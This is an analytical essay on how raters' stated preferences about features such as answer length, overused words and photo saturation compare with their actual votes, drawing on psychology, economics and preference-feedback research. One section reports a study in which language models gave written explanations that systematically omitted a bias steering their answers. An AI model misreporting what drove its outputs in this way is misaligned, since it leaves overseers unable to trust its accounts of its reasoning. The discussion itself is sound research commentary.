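Giving every model its own strength does not solve the problem. If a model always writes twice as much as its rivals, its strength can absorb the whole advantage, so it contributes almost nothing to the length coefficient. The coefficient comes mainly from comparisons in which a model wrote more or less than it usually does. A model may well write more when the extra length improves the answer. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right. The bias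 can also run the other way, because a model may ramble when it misinterprets a question. The coefficient can therefore overstate or understate the taste for padding.

Reading Scale AI's regression literally can also mislead. Voters favoured answers that took longer to load, though few people enjoy waiting. Scale AI suggests that users may take a delay as a sign of careful thought, but adds that an unmeasured factor could explain the pattern.

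Researchers could have a language model count the distinct claims in each answer, then add that count to the regression. This would help, but if the count had errors, the length coefficient would still include part of the effect of information. LMSYS said it planned to run randomised trials instead.

Trials also have to separate length from completeness. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) report that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or ungrammatical. The evaluators evidently gave accuracy less weight than one would hope. But an answer that is too short has usually left something out, so the result does not show that they preferred length itself.

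### Thirty pairs of abstracts

The most careful published experiment on stock wording is in Juzek and Ward's *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025). To find out whether human feedback explains why language models overuse certain words, they first identified those words.

Juzek and Ward took 9,853 abstracts of biomedical papers from 2020, before chatbots were in wide use, and cut each in half. They had two versions of Meta's small language model Llama 3.2 continue each abstract from its first half. Llama Base had been trained only to predict text, while Llama Instruct had been trained further, including on human preferences. Each version produced more than two million words, and Juzek and Ward compared how often each word occurred.

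| Word | Llama Base (per million words) | Llama Instruct (per million words) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 | 8,343% |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 | 4,794% |
| reliance | 1.2 | 40.1 | 3,194% |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 | 2,829% |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 | 2,591% |

The percentages are less precise than they look. In 2.3 million words, a rate of 0.6 per million is one or two occurrences, so another sample could easily have halved or doubled the figure for "nuanced". "Radar" is on the list because a few of the abstracts were about radar and Llama Instruct kept to the topic. The overall pattern is more reliable, since Llama Instruct used 814 words significantly more than Llama Base did, and 813 of those significantly more than the human authors did in the real second halves.

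Juzek and Ward then needed pairs of texts that differed in these words and little else. They reduced 50 abstracts to keywords and had Llama Instruct write 500 new abstracts from each set. They kept those of 90 to 110 words and dropped any that contained one of 21 notorious "AI words", such as "delve" and "realm", which left 8,710. Each got a score that added up the increases of its words:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{w} \frac{1}{1000} \times 100 \times \frac{f_I(w) - f_B(w)}{f_B(w)}$$

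Here $f_B(w)$ and $f_I(w)$ are the frequencies of word $w$ in Llama Base and Llama Instruct. For each original abstract, Juzek and Ward paired the lowest-scoring variant with the highest-scoring one, and they kept 30 pairs with large score gaps and similar lengths. The high-scoring variants averaged 7.2 points and 105 words, and the low-scoring ones averaged 1.7 points and 104 words.

These pairs are matched closely for length but more loosely for everything else. The two texts in a pair share a list of keywords, but Llama wrote each from scratch, so they can differ in sentence structure and in what they assert. Juzek and Ward inspected the pairs and saw no clear pattern of such differences, but they do not rule one out.

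The 400 participants were recruited to resemble the people who often do this work for AI companies. All came from Global South countries where English is an official or widely used language, and nine in ten were from Africa. Each participant saw 20 of the 30 pairs, in random left-right order, plus five items that tested attention and language skills. They were asked only which alternative they preferred overall.

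Juzek and Ward excluded 46.8% of participants from the analysis. Eleven had completed too few items, 158 had failed the attention checks, and another 18 had repeatedly answered faster than anyone could read. This left 213 people and 4,039 ratings, about 135 for each pair. They say this exclusion rate is normal for online studies, but it makes the ratings less like the votes that train reward models, which may include those of careless raters. They suggest that hurried raters might use impressive words as a shortcut for judging quality. If so, removing the fastest raters would make the preference look smaller than it is in practice.

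Participants chose the variant with more of the overused words in 52.4% of ratings. A chi-square test against an even split gave $\chi^2 = 9.4$ and p < 0.01.

The preference did not grow as the gap in scores between the two variants widened. A single "nuanced" adds about 8.3 points to a text's score, more than the average total for a high-scoring variant, so the pairs that contained it had the widest gaps. Participants chose the high-scoring variant in only 46.6% of those pairs, compared with 54.5% of the others. Juzek and Ward, who had not planned this comparison, suggest that "nuanced" may have caught people's attention and put them off.

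Juzek and Ward's earlier experiment supports the same conclusion. For *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), they recruited 201 people in India and showed them pairs of abstracts that ChatGPT had written with and without words from a list of 21. The 607 ratings left after exclusions showed no significant preference either way (p = 0.174). When the abstract opened with a sentence containing "delve", however, participants chose the version without the listed words about 58% of the time (p = 0.023). Some had probably heard that "delve" was a mark of AI writing. The method may also have contributed, since ChatGPT had to work several of the listed words into each abstract whether or not they fitted. In their later study, Juzek and Ward instead selected from texts that Llama had written freely.

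If raters turn against a stock phrase once they recognise it, votes from one year may not predict the next year's votes well. An estimate of $h$ for stock wording therefore needs a date and a list of the words it covers.

Neither experiment asked participants whether such words should count. As Juzek and Ward note, complaints about "delve" have come mostly from the Global North, while the people who rate outputs tend to live elsewhere. The 52.4% may mean that these raters departed from their own standard, or that they like the words.

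### How firm the 52.4% is

The chi-square test assumes that the 4,039 ratings are independent, but they came from 213 people judging the same 30 pairs. Juzek and Ward therefore also fitted a mixed model, a regression that allows for particular people and particular pairs leaning one way. It gave an average preference of 0.524 (z = 33.2, p < 0.001), which they took as confirmation.

That z value appears to compare 0.524 with zero, and a preference of zero would mean that nobody ever chose the high-scoring variant. The comparison that matters is with 0.5. The reported figures imply a standard error of $0.524/33.2 \approx 0.0158$, so

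$$z = \frac{0.524 - 0.5}{0.0158} \approx 1.5,$$

for which p is about 0.13. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 49% to 56% and includes an even split.

Most of this uncertainty comes from the small number of pairs. The mixed model's estimate of the variance between pairs was 0.006, so the preference in a given pair typically differed from the average by about 8 percentage points. With 30 pairs, that variation alone produces a standard error of $\sqrt{0.006/30} \approx 0.014$, however many people take part. The experiment is reasonable evidence that participants slightly preferred the high-scoring texts in this set, but weak evidence that people like overused words in general.

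### How many judgements an experiment needs

A skew of 52.4% is small but could still matter. Juzek and Ward hypothesize that preferences too slight to notice become entrenched when developers train on very large numbers of votes. Testing for such a small skew requires a sample large enough to detect it.

The usual target is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level if the skew is real. If the true share is $p$, the number of independent judgements needed is

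$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84 \times \sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2.$$

For $p = 0.524$, the numerator is about 1.40 and the denominator is 0.024, and squaring their ratio gives $n \approx 3{,}400$. Because the denominator is squared, halving the skew roughly quadruples $n$.

| True share choosing the version with more of the feature | Independent judgements needed |
|---|---|
| 51% | about 19,600 |
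| 52.4% | about 3,400 |
| 55% | about 780 |
| 60% | about 190 |

"Independent" is the demanding part. Someone who enjoys formal vocabulary will tend to pick the formal version in pair after pair, so her twentieth vote adds less than her first. In the extreme case, 3,400 votes from one person would establish that person's taste and nobody else's. If each person gives $m$ ratings and any two ratings by the same person have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ ratings are worth only

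$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 20 ratings each and a correlation of just 0.05, the divisor is 1.95. The experiment then needs about 6,600 ratings from 330 people.

The same reasoning applies to repeated ratings of one pair. The standard error in Juzek and Ward's mixed model is about what they would have got from 1,000 independent judgements, a quarter of the number they collected. An experiment with 1,000 independent judgements would detect a true share of 52.4% only about a third of the time.

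The most efficient way to increase power is to spread the ratings over more pairs. If pairs vary as much as they did in that study, and ignoring the correlation among each person's ratings, about 410 pairs with ten ratings each, or 4,100 ratings, would give 80% power. With 135 ratings per pair, the same power would require 106 pairs and more than 14,000 ratings. With fewer than about 80 pairs, no number of raters would be enough to reach 80% power.

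A small experiment that finds no skew is only weak evidence that none exists. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested five features with 100 pairs per feature, and their raters mildly disfavoured the answers rewritten to have more of them. This makes a strong preference for those features unlikely, but the experiment could have missed a skew of one or two points.

### Saturation and contrast

An experiment on pictures has to allow for people liking some of a feature but disliking a lot of it. In *Chroma Variations and Perceived Quality of Color Images of Natural Scenes* (1997), Elena Fedorovskaya, Huib de Ridder and Frans Blommaert made the colours in photographs weaker or stronger and asked people to judge the results. Ratings of quality rose with added colour and then fell. People most liked versions that were slightly more colourful than the ones they judged most natural.

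That small difference resembles the rater gap. Someone who believes that a documentary photograph should look natural may still choose one that is a little more vivid than nature. But a viewer who calls a picture less natural is describing it, and may think vividness is a good reason to prefer it. If a reward model's score keeps rising at heavy saturation, where people's preference falls, the discrepancy at that level is a model gap.

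A regression with a single coefficient for saturation will miss this shape. Suppose that liking, on the logit scale, depends on saturation $s$ as

$$u(s) = -2(s - 1.2)^2,$$

where $s = 1$ is the original picture and people like it best with 20% more colour. Three researchers who each compare a less saturated version with a more saturated one would then reach three different conclusions:

| Versions compared | Share choosing the more saturated one | Apparent conclusion |
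|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 1.0 | 56% | People like saturation |
| 1.0 and 1.4 | 50% | Saturation makes no difference |
| 1.0 and 1.6 | 44% | People dislike saturation |

These numbers are invented, but the problem occurs in real research. *Aesthetics Without Semantics* (Parraga, Penacchio and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on beauty has often used too narrow a range of pictures. Most large collections come from photography sites and competitions, where few people submit ugly work. In AVA, a widely used collection of 250,000 photographs, most average ratings lie between 4.5 and 6.5 on a ten-point scale. In such data, a relation that rises and then falls can look like a steady rise or fall.

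To widen the range, Parraga and colleagues built a collection of 10,426 images and had 100 people rate each one. They used natural scenes such as rocks, trees and water to reduce the effect of feelings about people or objects on the ratings. They also devised a method for making ugly images. Adding these to a set of mostly beautiful images could change the relation between a measured feature and the ratings, and sometimes reverse it. Votes on AI-generated pictures could likewise misrepresent how vividness relates to preference if every generator in the collection already produces vivid pictures.

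Raters' responses also depend on the subject matter. Parraga and colleagues review studies in which colour, contrast and saturation predicted preferences only modestly and people's preferences differed widely. In one of those studies, how much people liked a colour depended on how much they liked the objects they associated with it. A result from landscapes may therefore not hold for portraits, where strong saturation turns skin orange.

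To test for disowned features, researchers can make several versions of each picture, from well below its original saturation to well above, and have people choose between them. They can then plot the share of votes against saturation to see where it peaks for each kind of request. The peak may be hard to locate. In the invented example, people would choose the best version over the original only 52% of the time, and detecting that preference would take about 4,900 independent judgements. The decline at high saturation is easier to detect because votes there split less evenly.

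An edit can change more than the feature being tested. Strong saturation can push colours to the limit of what a screen displays, which wipes out detail in a red flower or a blue sky. Raising contrast by the same rule in the red, green and blue channels also makes most colours more saturated, so raters who prefer the result could be responding to either change. Raising contrast in lightness alone avoids this. A placebo edit of similar size, such as a slight crop, helps show whether raters are reacting to the feature or to signs of editing.

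## How accurately people report what moved their choices

A rater who says "I ignored length" is claiming that length didn't influence her votes, and researchers can check this against the votes themselves. If such claims were reliable, researchers could ask raters what had swayed them and skip most of the experiments. But if the claims are often false, a rater can sincerely disown a feature and still reward it while believing that she ignores it. Psychologists have argued since the 1970s about how often people misjudge what influenced them. Economists have studied a question closer to the rater's case, which is whether people ignored the things they say they ignored.

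### Four identical pairs of stockings

The best-known evidence that people misreport what moved their choices comes from Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In a shop study presented as a consumer survey, they asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings, laid out in a row, was the best quality, and why. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned its position. When interviewers asked directly whether position could have had an effect, virtually everyone denied it.

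People also report being influenced by things that had no detectable effect on them. In another experiment, 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the extract, but 86% of those who had read it said that it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted much the same effect as those readers reported.

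Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their judgements by inferring a plausible cause, not by observing the actual one. Their explanations are right when the actual cause is noticeable and plausible. On this theory, raters will name accuracy as a reason whether or not it moved them, and deny being moved by gloss because it does not seem a plausible reason.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged weaknesses in their evidence. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and people might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly rather than because they were unaware of it.

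Smith and Miller objected in a 1978 reply that Nisbett and Wilson had stated their theory in a way that no evidence could refute, and that several of the supporting studies used the wrong statistical tests. When they reanalysed one of those studies, they found clear evidence that people did have access to what had influenced them.

*Unconscious influences on decision making* (Newell and Shanks, 2014) points out a further problem with the stocking experiment. People may have inspected the stockings from left to right and switched to the next pair whenever it seemed as good as the last. Someone who does this ends up choosing the rightmost pair, but she can truthfully deny that position mattered to her. Similarly, a rater who wants one more useful fact will tend to vote for longer answers, and can truthfully deny caring about length.

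In reply, Sher and Winkielman (2014) agreed that many of the questions put to participants were poor, but argued that Newell and Shanks understated the remaining evidence for unconscious influence. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argued that the stocking experiment is not evidence against introspection, because introspection properly concerns the process of deciding, not the causes behind it. That may be a sound defense of introspection, but it doesn't make raters' reports more useful for studying disowned features, where researchers need to know what caused the choice.

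One of the commentaries published with Newell and Shanks's article argues that identical stockings give people no good reason to prefer one pair, so any reason they offer will be wrong. Such errors are weak evidence of how accurately people explain choices they made for real reasons. In rating experiments, the two items in a matched pair are nearly as alike as the stockings, so asking raters why they chose one encourages them to invent reasons. It is better to ask about a run of ordinary comparisons.

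Readers also can't easily spot an invented reason. In a choice-blindness experiment, the experimenter secretly swaps the option a person chose for the one they rejected and then asks them to explain their choice. Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, compared the wording of explanations for real and swapped choices and found very few differences.

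### Reports compared with fitted weights

To score the accuracy of a report, researchers need an independent estimate of what influenced the choice. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, obtained one by fitting models to each person's choices. Their five studies had 1,144 participants. In three of the studies, people made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, each described in a table of nine attributes, such as a home's size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The researchers told participants to pay attention to how they chose, but not that they would be asked about it. Afterwards, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute, from "Didn't care about it at all" to "It completely determined my choices".

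Studies in the 1970s and 1980s assumed that everyone weighs all the attributes and adds up the results. Morris and colleagues also allowed for three shortcuts: using a single attribute, giving equal weight to every attribute that counts, and noting which option is better on an attribute but not by how much. Only 40% of participants used the weigh-and-add method. The older studies therefore compared many people's reports with the wrong model, which probably made the reports look less accurate than they were.

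The main measure of accuracy was the correlation, for each person, between the nine reported weights and the nine fitted ones.

| Study | Average correlation | Average correlation without people who used a single attribute | Average error per weight (weights run from −1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes, same choices for everyone | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| Homes, new choices for each person | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.12 |
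| Films | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.21 |

These figures are much better than specialists expected. Morris and colleagues described the task with homes to 147 decision scientists, who forecast a correlation of 0.44 on average.

People might have reported their weights accurately without introspection, by remembering their choices and inferring the weights from them. The other two studies tested this. Each of about 420 observers saw all the choices of one earlier participant and tried to report that person's weights, with a bonus for accuracy. The observers' average correlation was lower than the original participants' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, although the original participants had no bonus. People therefore seem to know something about their own choices that an observer can't infer from seeing them, though memories of choices made outside the experiment could explain part of the difference.

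A high correlation does not mean that a particular denial is true. Suppose a rater's votes give these weights to five features, and her report is perfect except that she denies the influence of length:

| | Accuracy | Completeness | Clarity | Tone | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated weight | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Reported weight | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |

The correlation is 0.98 and the average error is 0.04, so her report is very accurate by either measure. But it is wrong about the only feature relevant to the test for disowned features. The correlation depends mostly on features with large weights, and disowned features usually have small ones.

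Influences were also easier to report in the experiments than in rating, because the attributes were labeled. A table with a row for "kitchen quality" makes it obvious that people could be using kitchen quality, while a picture has no label for its gloss. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that influences may be harder to report when the options do not spell out their attributes, and that people may not want to know or admit some of their biases.

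Accuracy also varied widely between people. Some participants reported their weights almost perfectly, and others did worse than chance. Morris and colleagues tested whether measures such as reasoning ability, experience with the kind of choice, and how much insight people thought they had into themselves predicted who would be accurate, and none did. A researcher therefore cannot identify trustworthy reporters by asking raters how well they know themselves.

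After asking whether people had used each shortcut, Morris and colleagues asked whether one *should* choose that way, but they left the answers to this second question out of their analysis. Comparing the two sets of answers would show how often people report how they think one should choose when asked how they did choose.

### Features that people say they ignored

The closest parallel to "I ignored length" comes from choice experiments, which economists use to estimate what people would pay for things like a quieter train or a cleaner bay. Participants choose repeatedly between options that differ in several attributes. Many say afterwards that they ignored some of the attributes, which economists call attribute non-attendance. *Non-Attendance to Attribute Non-Attendance in Stated Preference Research* (Hindsley, Morgan and Whitehead, 2026) cites a review of 32 articles in which, on average,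 47% of people attended to every attribute.

Researchers identify non-attendance in two ways. For stated non-attendance, they ask. They can then test the answers by giving an attribute one weight among people who said they ignored it and another among everyone else:

$$\text{contribution of } F = \big[(1-d_i)\,\beta_{\text{used}} + d_i\,\beta_{\text{ignored}}\big]\,x_F$$

Here $x_F$ is the amount of attribute $F$ in an option, and $d_i$ is 1 if person $i$ claims to have ignored $F$ and 0 otherwise. If the claims are literally true, the estimate of $\beta_{\text{ignored}}$ should be close to zero.

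For inferred non-attendance, researchers don't need to ask anyone. They assume that the sample contains a group who use $F$ and a group who give it exactly zero weight, and estimate how large each group is:

$$P(\text{choices of } i) = \pi \prod_t P_{it}(\beta) \;+\; (1-\pi)\prod_t P_{it}(\beta \text{ with } \beta_F = 0)$$

$P_{it}$ is the probability of the choice that person $i$ made in task $t$, and $\pi$ is the share of people who use $F$. Someone whose choices never follow $F$ over many tasks raises the estimate of $1-\pi$. With $k$ attributes there are $2^k$ combinations of used and ignored attributes, so researchers often simplify. Hindsley and colleagues allowed for two groups, one that used every attribute and one that used none. The second group made up 24% of the sample in a survey about restoring an estuary and 45% in a survey about fishing trips. People who use no attributes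 choose at random, so that group may include careless participants as well as people with a considered reason to ignore the attributes.

In *Impact of unimportant attributes in stated choice surveys*, Hess (2014) tested people's statements about what they had ignored, using a survey of 916 British rail travellers. Each traveller made eight choices between three trips that differed in fare, journey time, ticket flexibility, guaranteed seat reservation and free wifi. Hess then asked which of the last three they had ignored. About two thirds said they had ignored the wifi.

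The table gives the estimated weights on the logit scale. The percentages, calculated from those weights, are the share of people who would choose a trip with the attribute over an otherwise identical trip without it.

| Attribute | Weight among people who said they ignored it | Weight among everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible ticket | 0.27 (57%) | 0.86 (70%) |
| Reserved seat | 0.22 (56%) | 1.14 (76%) |
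| Free wifi | 0.20 (55%) | 1.01 (73%) |

People who said they had ignored an attribute gave it between a fifth and a third of the weight that others did. All three of their weights differed significantly from zero, and a model that set them to zero fitted the choices worse. Hess notes that earlier studies, including a 2010 paper he wrote with David Hensher, had repeatedly found the same thing.

The remaining weights are small, but about as large as the effects that matter for disowned features. In Chatbot Arena, a response that was longer by one standard deviation won about 56% of votes. An effect of that size could appear even if every voter claimed to have ignored length.

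Chalak, Abiad and Balcombe (2016), in *Joint Use of Attribute Importance Rankings and Non-attendance Data in Choice Experiments*, found similar results with a different method. They interviewed 293 people in Beirut about shawarma sandwiches that differed in price, size, shop location and food-safety certification. After twelve choices, interviewers asked whether people had considered each attribute. The model multiplied the weight of any attribute that a person claimed to have ignored by a factor $\rho$, which was estimated at 0.26. A value of 0 would mean that such claims were literally true, and 1 that they made no difference to the choices.

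A second group, of 304 people, also saw how much each option reduced the risk of food poisoning. With this extra attribute, more people claimed to have ignored the shop's location (55%, up from 40%) and the size of the sandwich (47%, up from 35%). But $\rho$ rose to 0.44, so a claim to have ignored an attribute went with a smaller reduction in its weight than in the first group. Chalak and colleagues suggest that the harder task changed what people said afterwards more than it changed how they chose. If so, raters who compare long, complicated answers may be more likely to say that they ignored something, and less accurate when they do.

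### Why the weights are smaller but not zero

People who say they ignored an attribute often mean that it mattered less to them than the rest. A traveller might well say she ignored free wifi if she never gave up a cheaper fare for it, even though she would take it if everything else were equal. The people in Beirut also ranked the attributes by importance, and they had no difficulty ranking several that they had just said they ignored, so these were not all equally irrelevant to them.

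People also ignore attributes for different reasons. In *Attending to the reasons for attribute non-attendance in Choice Experiments*, Alemu, Mørkbak and colleagues (2013) asked participants for theirs. Some had ignored an attribute because they did not care about it, and their choices bore this out. Others said they had ignored one to make choosing easier, but their choices showed that they had not ignored it completely. A third group had ignored an attribute as a kind of protest, which reveals nothing about their preferences. A rater who says "I ignored the formatting" might likewise mean that she doesn't care about it or that she was trying to get through the task.

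An average also cannot show whether everyone in a group gives the feature a little weight or a few people give it a lot. If everyone who said they ignored free wifi actually gave it a weight of 0.20, they would choose the trip with wifi 55% of the time. The figure would be the same if about one in five gave it the full weight of 1.01 and the others truly ignored it. Most denials would then be true and a few badly wrong, and a developer could deal with the problem by finding those few raters. That would not work if almost every denial were slightly false.

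Inferring non-attendance from people's choices does not establish that they ignored a feature, because giving it a very small weight leads to nearly the same choices as giving it none. A model that assumes some people give the feature zero weight will tend to put people with small weights in that group.

### Judging musicians by sight

Raters of pictures and prose judge quality, which is less clearly defined than the price of a train ticket. Chia-Jung Tsay's *Sight over sound in the judgment of music performance* (2013) tested such judgements by asking participants to pick the winners of classical music competitions from short recordings of the finalists. Participants consistently said that sound was the most important information, but both novices and professional musicians identified the winners reliably only from silent video, not from sound alone or video with sound. Tsay concluded that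 people depend mainly on what they see when they judge a musical performance.

*Sight-over-sound judgments of music performances are replicable effects with limited interpretability*, a 2018 follow-up by Samuel Mehr, Daniel Scannell and Ellen Winner, reports that the effect replicates but is hard to interpret. One difficulty is that the task measures how well people guess a jury's decision. Finalists in a major competition may sound almost equally good, and then listening carefully won't reveal the winner, however much weight the listener gives to sound.

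For a more direct test, researchers could pair the same soundtrack with footage of a restrained performer and an expressive one, and ask people which performance sounds better. Any consistent preference would have to come from the footage. Without such a test, Tsay's results are suggestive evidence that people misjudge what moves them in matters of taste. It is also unclear whether participants who said that sound mattered most were describing how they judge musicians or how they think musicians ought to be judged.

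### How a denial can be wrong

The simplest explanation for a false denial is that the rater did not notice the feature. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) had 300 people compare chatbot answers that stayed blurred except where they pointed the mouse. Participants were especially likely to skip the later parts of answers. A rater who skips the last two paragraphs can't tell whether they are padding, but she can see that they are there and may take them as a sign of thoroughness. To check whether raters noticed a feature, researchers can show them some pairs again after the voting and ask which version is longer or glossier, since a rater who can't tell is in no position to say whether the difference influenced her.

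One feature can also change how good the others seem. In *The Halo Effect* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), students watched one of two interviews with the same college teacher, who had a European accent and behaved warmly in one and coldly in the other. Those who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while those who saw the cold version found them irritating. The students denied that their liking for him had affected these ratings. Those who saw the cold version believed the reverse, that his accent and mannerisms had made them dislike him.

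Gloss could work in the same way. Suppose a rater votes according to how well composed a picture seems, and gloss makes pictures seem better composed:

$$u = a\,q + b\,g, \qquad q = q_0 + c\,g$$

Here $u$ is how much she likes the picture, $g$ is its gloss, $q$ is how good the composition looks to her, and $q_0$ is how good it would look without gloss. The total effect of gloss is $b + ac$. If $b = 0$, she is right that gloss was not a separate reason for her vote, but if $a = 1$ and $c = 0.24$, she will still choose the version with one more unit of gloss 56% of the time. Researchers can measure the total effect with matched pairs. If they instead asked raters to score the composition and held those scores constant in a regression, they would estimate $b$ and leave out $ac$.

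Some raters know that a feature influenced them but don't want to tell an employer that they preferred an answer because it was long or had emoji in it. An anonymous form or a bonus for accuracy may help. Morris and colleagues paid observers according to how closely their reports matched the fitted weights, and researchers could pay raters the same way for reports about themselves. If more raters admit the influence when they are paid for accuracy, some of the earlier denials were probably attempts to look serious.

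Finally, a rater asked whether length affected her choices may say no because she thinks it shouldn't have. If it did, her answer is false, but it still shows what standard she holds. Asking "How much did length affect your choices?" and then "How much should it have?" makes the difference between the questions obvious and lets raters admit that length influenced them without endorsing it.

### When the rater is a language model

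Language models that act as raters can also report what influenced them. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's 2024 models GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the choices of 100 imaginary customers, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat. Each customer had randomly generated weights for five attributes. The models saw only the choices, but the weights they later reported correlated at 0.54 and 0.50, respectively, with the weights inferred from their own choices. Without this training, the correlations were close to zero, so common sense about what people like does not explain the result. Training on examples of accurate reports raised the correlations to about 0.75 for customers whose weights the examples had not included.

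This is evidence that models can report their weights when asked directly, but they may not mention an influence unprompted. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions whose right answer was always option A. This pushed the models towards answering A on new questions, but their written explanations systematically left out this influence. Those models were answering questions rather than comparing outputs. Still, if an AI judge's explanation doesn't mention length, that is only weak evidence that length had no effect, especially if the judge was told to ignore it. Researchers can test for an effect directly by having the judge compare thousands of matched pairs at little cost.

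### Comparing stated and estimated weights, rater by rater

For human raters, researchers can combine these methods into a check that shows how far to believe a denial about a feature F:

1. Have each rater vote on ordinary pairs, with about 20 matched pairs for F mixed in. Draw these from a large pool, and don't mention F.
2. Include some matched pairs that differ in something that clearly should count, such as a factual error, to serve as a benchmark.
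3. After the voting, ask how much each of several features affected the rater's choices, and then, separately, how much each should have. Include one feature that never differed between the outputs. A rater who says that it affected her is guessing.
4. Estimate the weight of F and of the benchmark from the matched pairs.
5. Compare the stated weights with the estimated ones.

Stated weights come from a slider and estimated weights are in logits, so subtracting one from the other makes no sense. Researchers can instead divide each weight by the weight on a benchmark feature, here factual errors, and compare the ratios. If a rater gives factual errors 80 out of 100 and length 8, she claims that length had a tenth as much influence as factual errors. If her estimated weights are 1.2 and 0.24, the estimated ratio is a fifth, twice what she claims.

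Twenty pairs are too few to show that an individual rater's denial is false. A rater with no preference will choose the version with more of F at least 13 times out of 20 about 13% of the time by chance. Detecting a 56% preference in one rater would take about 540 votes, so researchers have to pool raters who made the same claim. If 100 raters deny that F influenced them and choose the version with more of it in 56% of their 2,000 votes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 53% to 59%, assuming a correlation of 0.05 between votes by the same rater. This interval excludes 50%, so their denials are false on average.

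The spread of individual results helps show whether everyone has a slight preference or a few people have a strong one. In the wifi example, both possibilities gave an average of 55%. With 20 votes per person, the standard deviation between people would be about 11 percentage points if everyone had the same slight preference, and between 14 and 15 points if one person in five had a strong preference and the rest had none. A sample of 100 people is usually enough to distinguish the two.

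Each combination of statement and estimate for a group of raters has a different meaning:

| What the raters say about F's influence | Estimated weight of F | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| It had none | Close to zero | The denial is believable |
| It had none | Clearly positive | They did not notice F, F changed how good the rest seemed, they did not want to admit it, or they stated a standard |
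| It had some | Clearly positive | They know what moved them, and their answer to "should" shows whether they regard it as a lapse |
| It had some | Close to zero | They named F because it sounded like a plausible reason |

For raters who say that F should have had no weight, the rater gap equals F's estimated weight, whatever they believe about their own votes.

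## Whether the rater's statement or the rater's choice should prevail

Suppose a rater says that saturation should not count when she compares documentary photographs, but she tends to vote for the more saturated photograph in matched pairs. If her stated standard should prevail, those votes are mistakes, and a generator that scores higher because of them exploits her. If her votes should prevail, the generator has given her what she likes, and she is wrong about her own taste.

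### The case for the statement

Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* offers a reason to side with the statement. People have desires about their own desires, and Frankfurt focused on second-order volitions, in which someone wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory* gives his example of a psychologist who wants to feel a craving for drugs in order to understand her patients, but doesn't want to take any. She has a second-order desire but not a second-order volition. An unwilling addict has both, because he wants his desire to abstain to be the one that moves him. When he gives in to his craving, he can say that he was moved by "a force other than his own", as Frankfurt puts it in a passage quoted in Pomona College's lecture notes.

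A rater who wishes that bright colours would stop swaying her votes resembles the addict, though much less is at stake. But a rater who says "saturation should not count" may mean only that a competent judge of documentary photographs ignores saturation, and she may be happy to hang vivid pictures at home. That standard is still a reason to discount her votes if she was asked which picture is the better documentary photograph, but it has little bearing on them if she was asked which she likes more.

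The philosopher Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is just one more desire, and that being about other desires gives it no special authority. One reply is that a standard earns its authority by surviving reflection. The statistician Leonard Savage supplied a famous example in 1954, when he considered four gambles that pay according to which of 100 lottery tickets is drawn:

| Ticket drawn | Gamble 1 | Gamble 2 | Gamble 3 | Gamble 4 |
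|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $0 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 2–11 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 |
| 12–100 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 | $0 |

Before he laid out the gambles this way, Savage preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, as many people do. The table shows why these preferences are hard to reconcile. Within each pair, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble he picks, so only the first eleven tickets can matter. On those tickets, Gamble 1 is identical to Gamble 3, and Gamble 2 is identical to Gamble 4. Savage switched to Gamble 3 and wrote that he had "corrected an error". A rater who sees that her votes follow saturation might also call those votes errors.

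### The case for the choice

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, doubt that Savage uncovered a preference he had held all along. His theory required only that his two preferences be consistent, so he could equally well have kept his preference for Gamble 4 and given up the one for Gamble 1. He decided which to give up by imagining a third choice, between a sure $500,000 and a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000, and going with his taste there. A rater whose votes conflict with her standard can likewise become consistent by voting differently or by dropping the standard, and consistency alone is no reason to prefer one to the other.

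Infante and colleagues object more broadly to preference purification, in which economists treat inconsistent choices as errors and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without those errors. They argue that this assumes a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. In their example, Joe takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria according to which is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner has Joe's feelings but also perfect information, unlimited reasoning power and complete self-control. He knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give and how much good the fruit would do, but he cannot calculate how much pleasure is worth how much health. If his reasons leave the question open, he makes no mistake by following his inclination, which still depends on the display. Removing every error from Joe's reasoning may therefore fail to reveal a stable preference.

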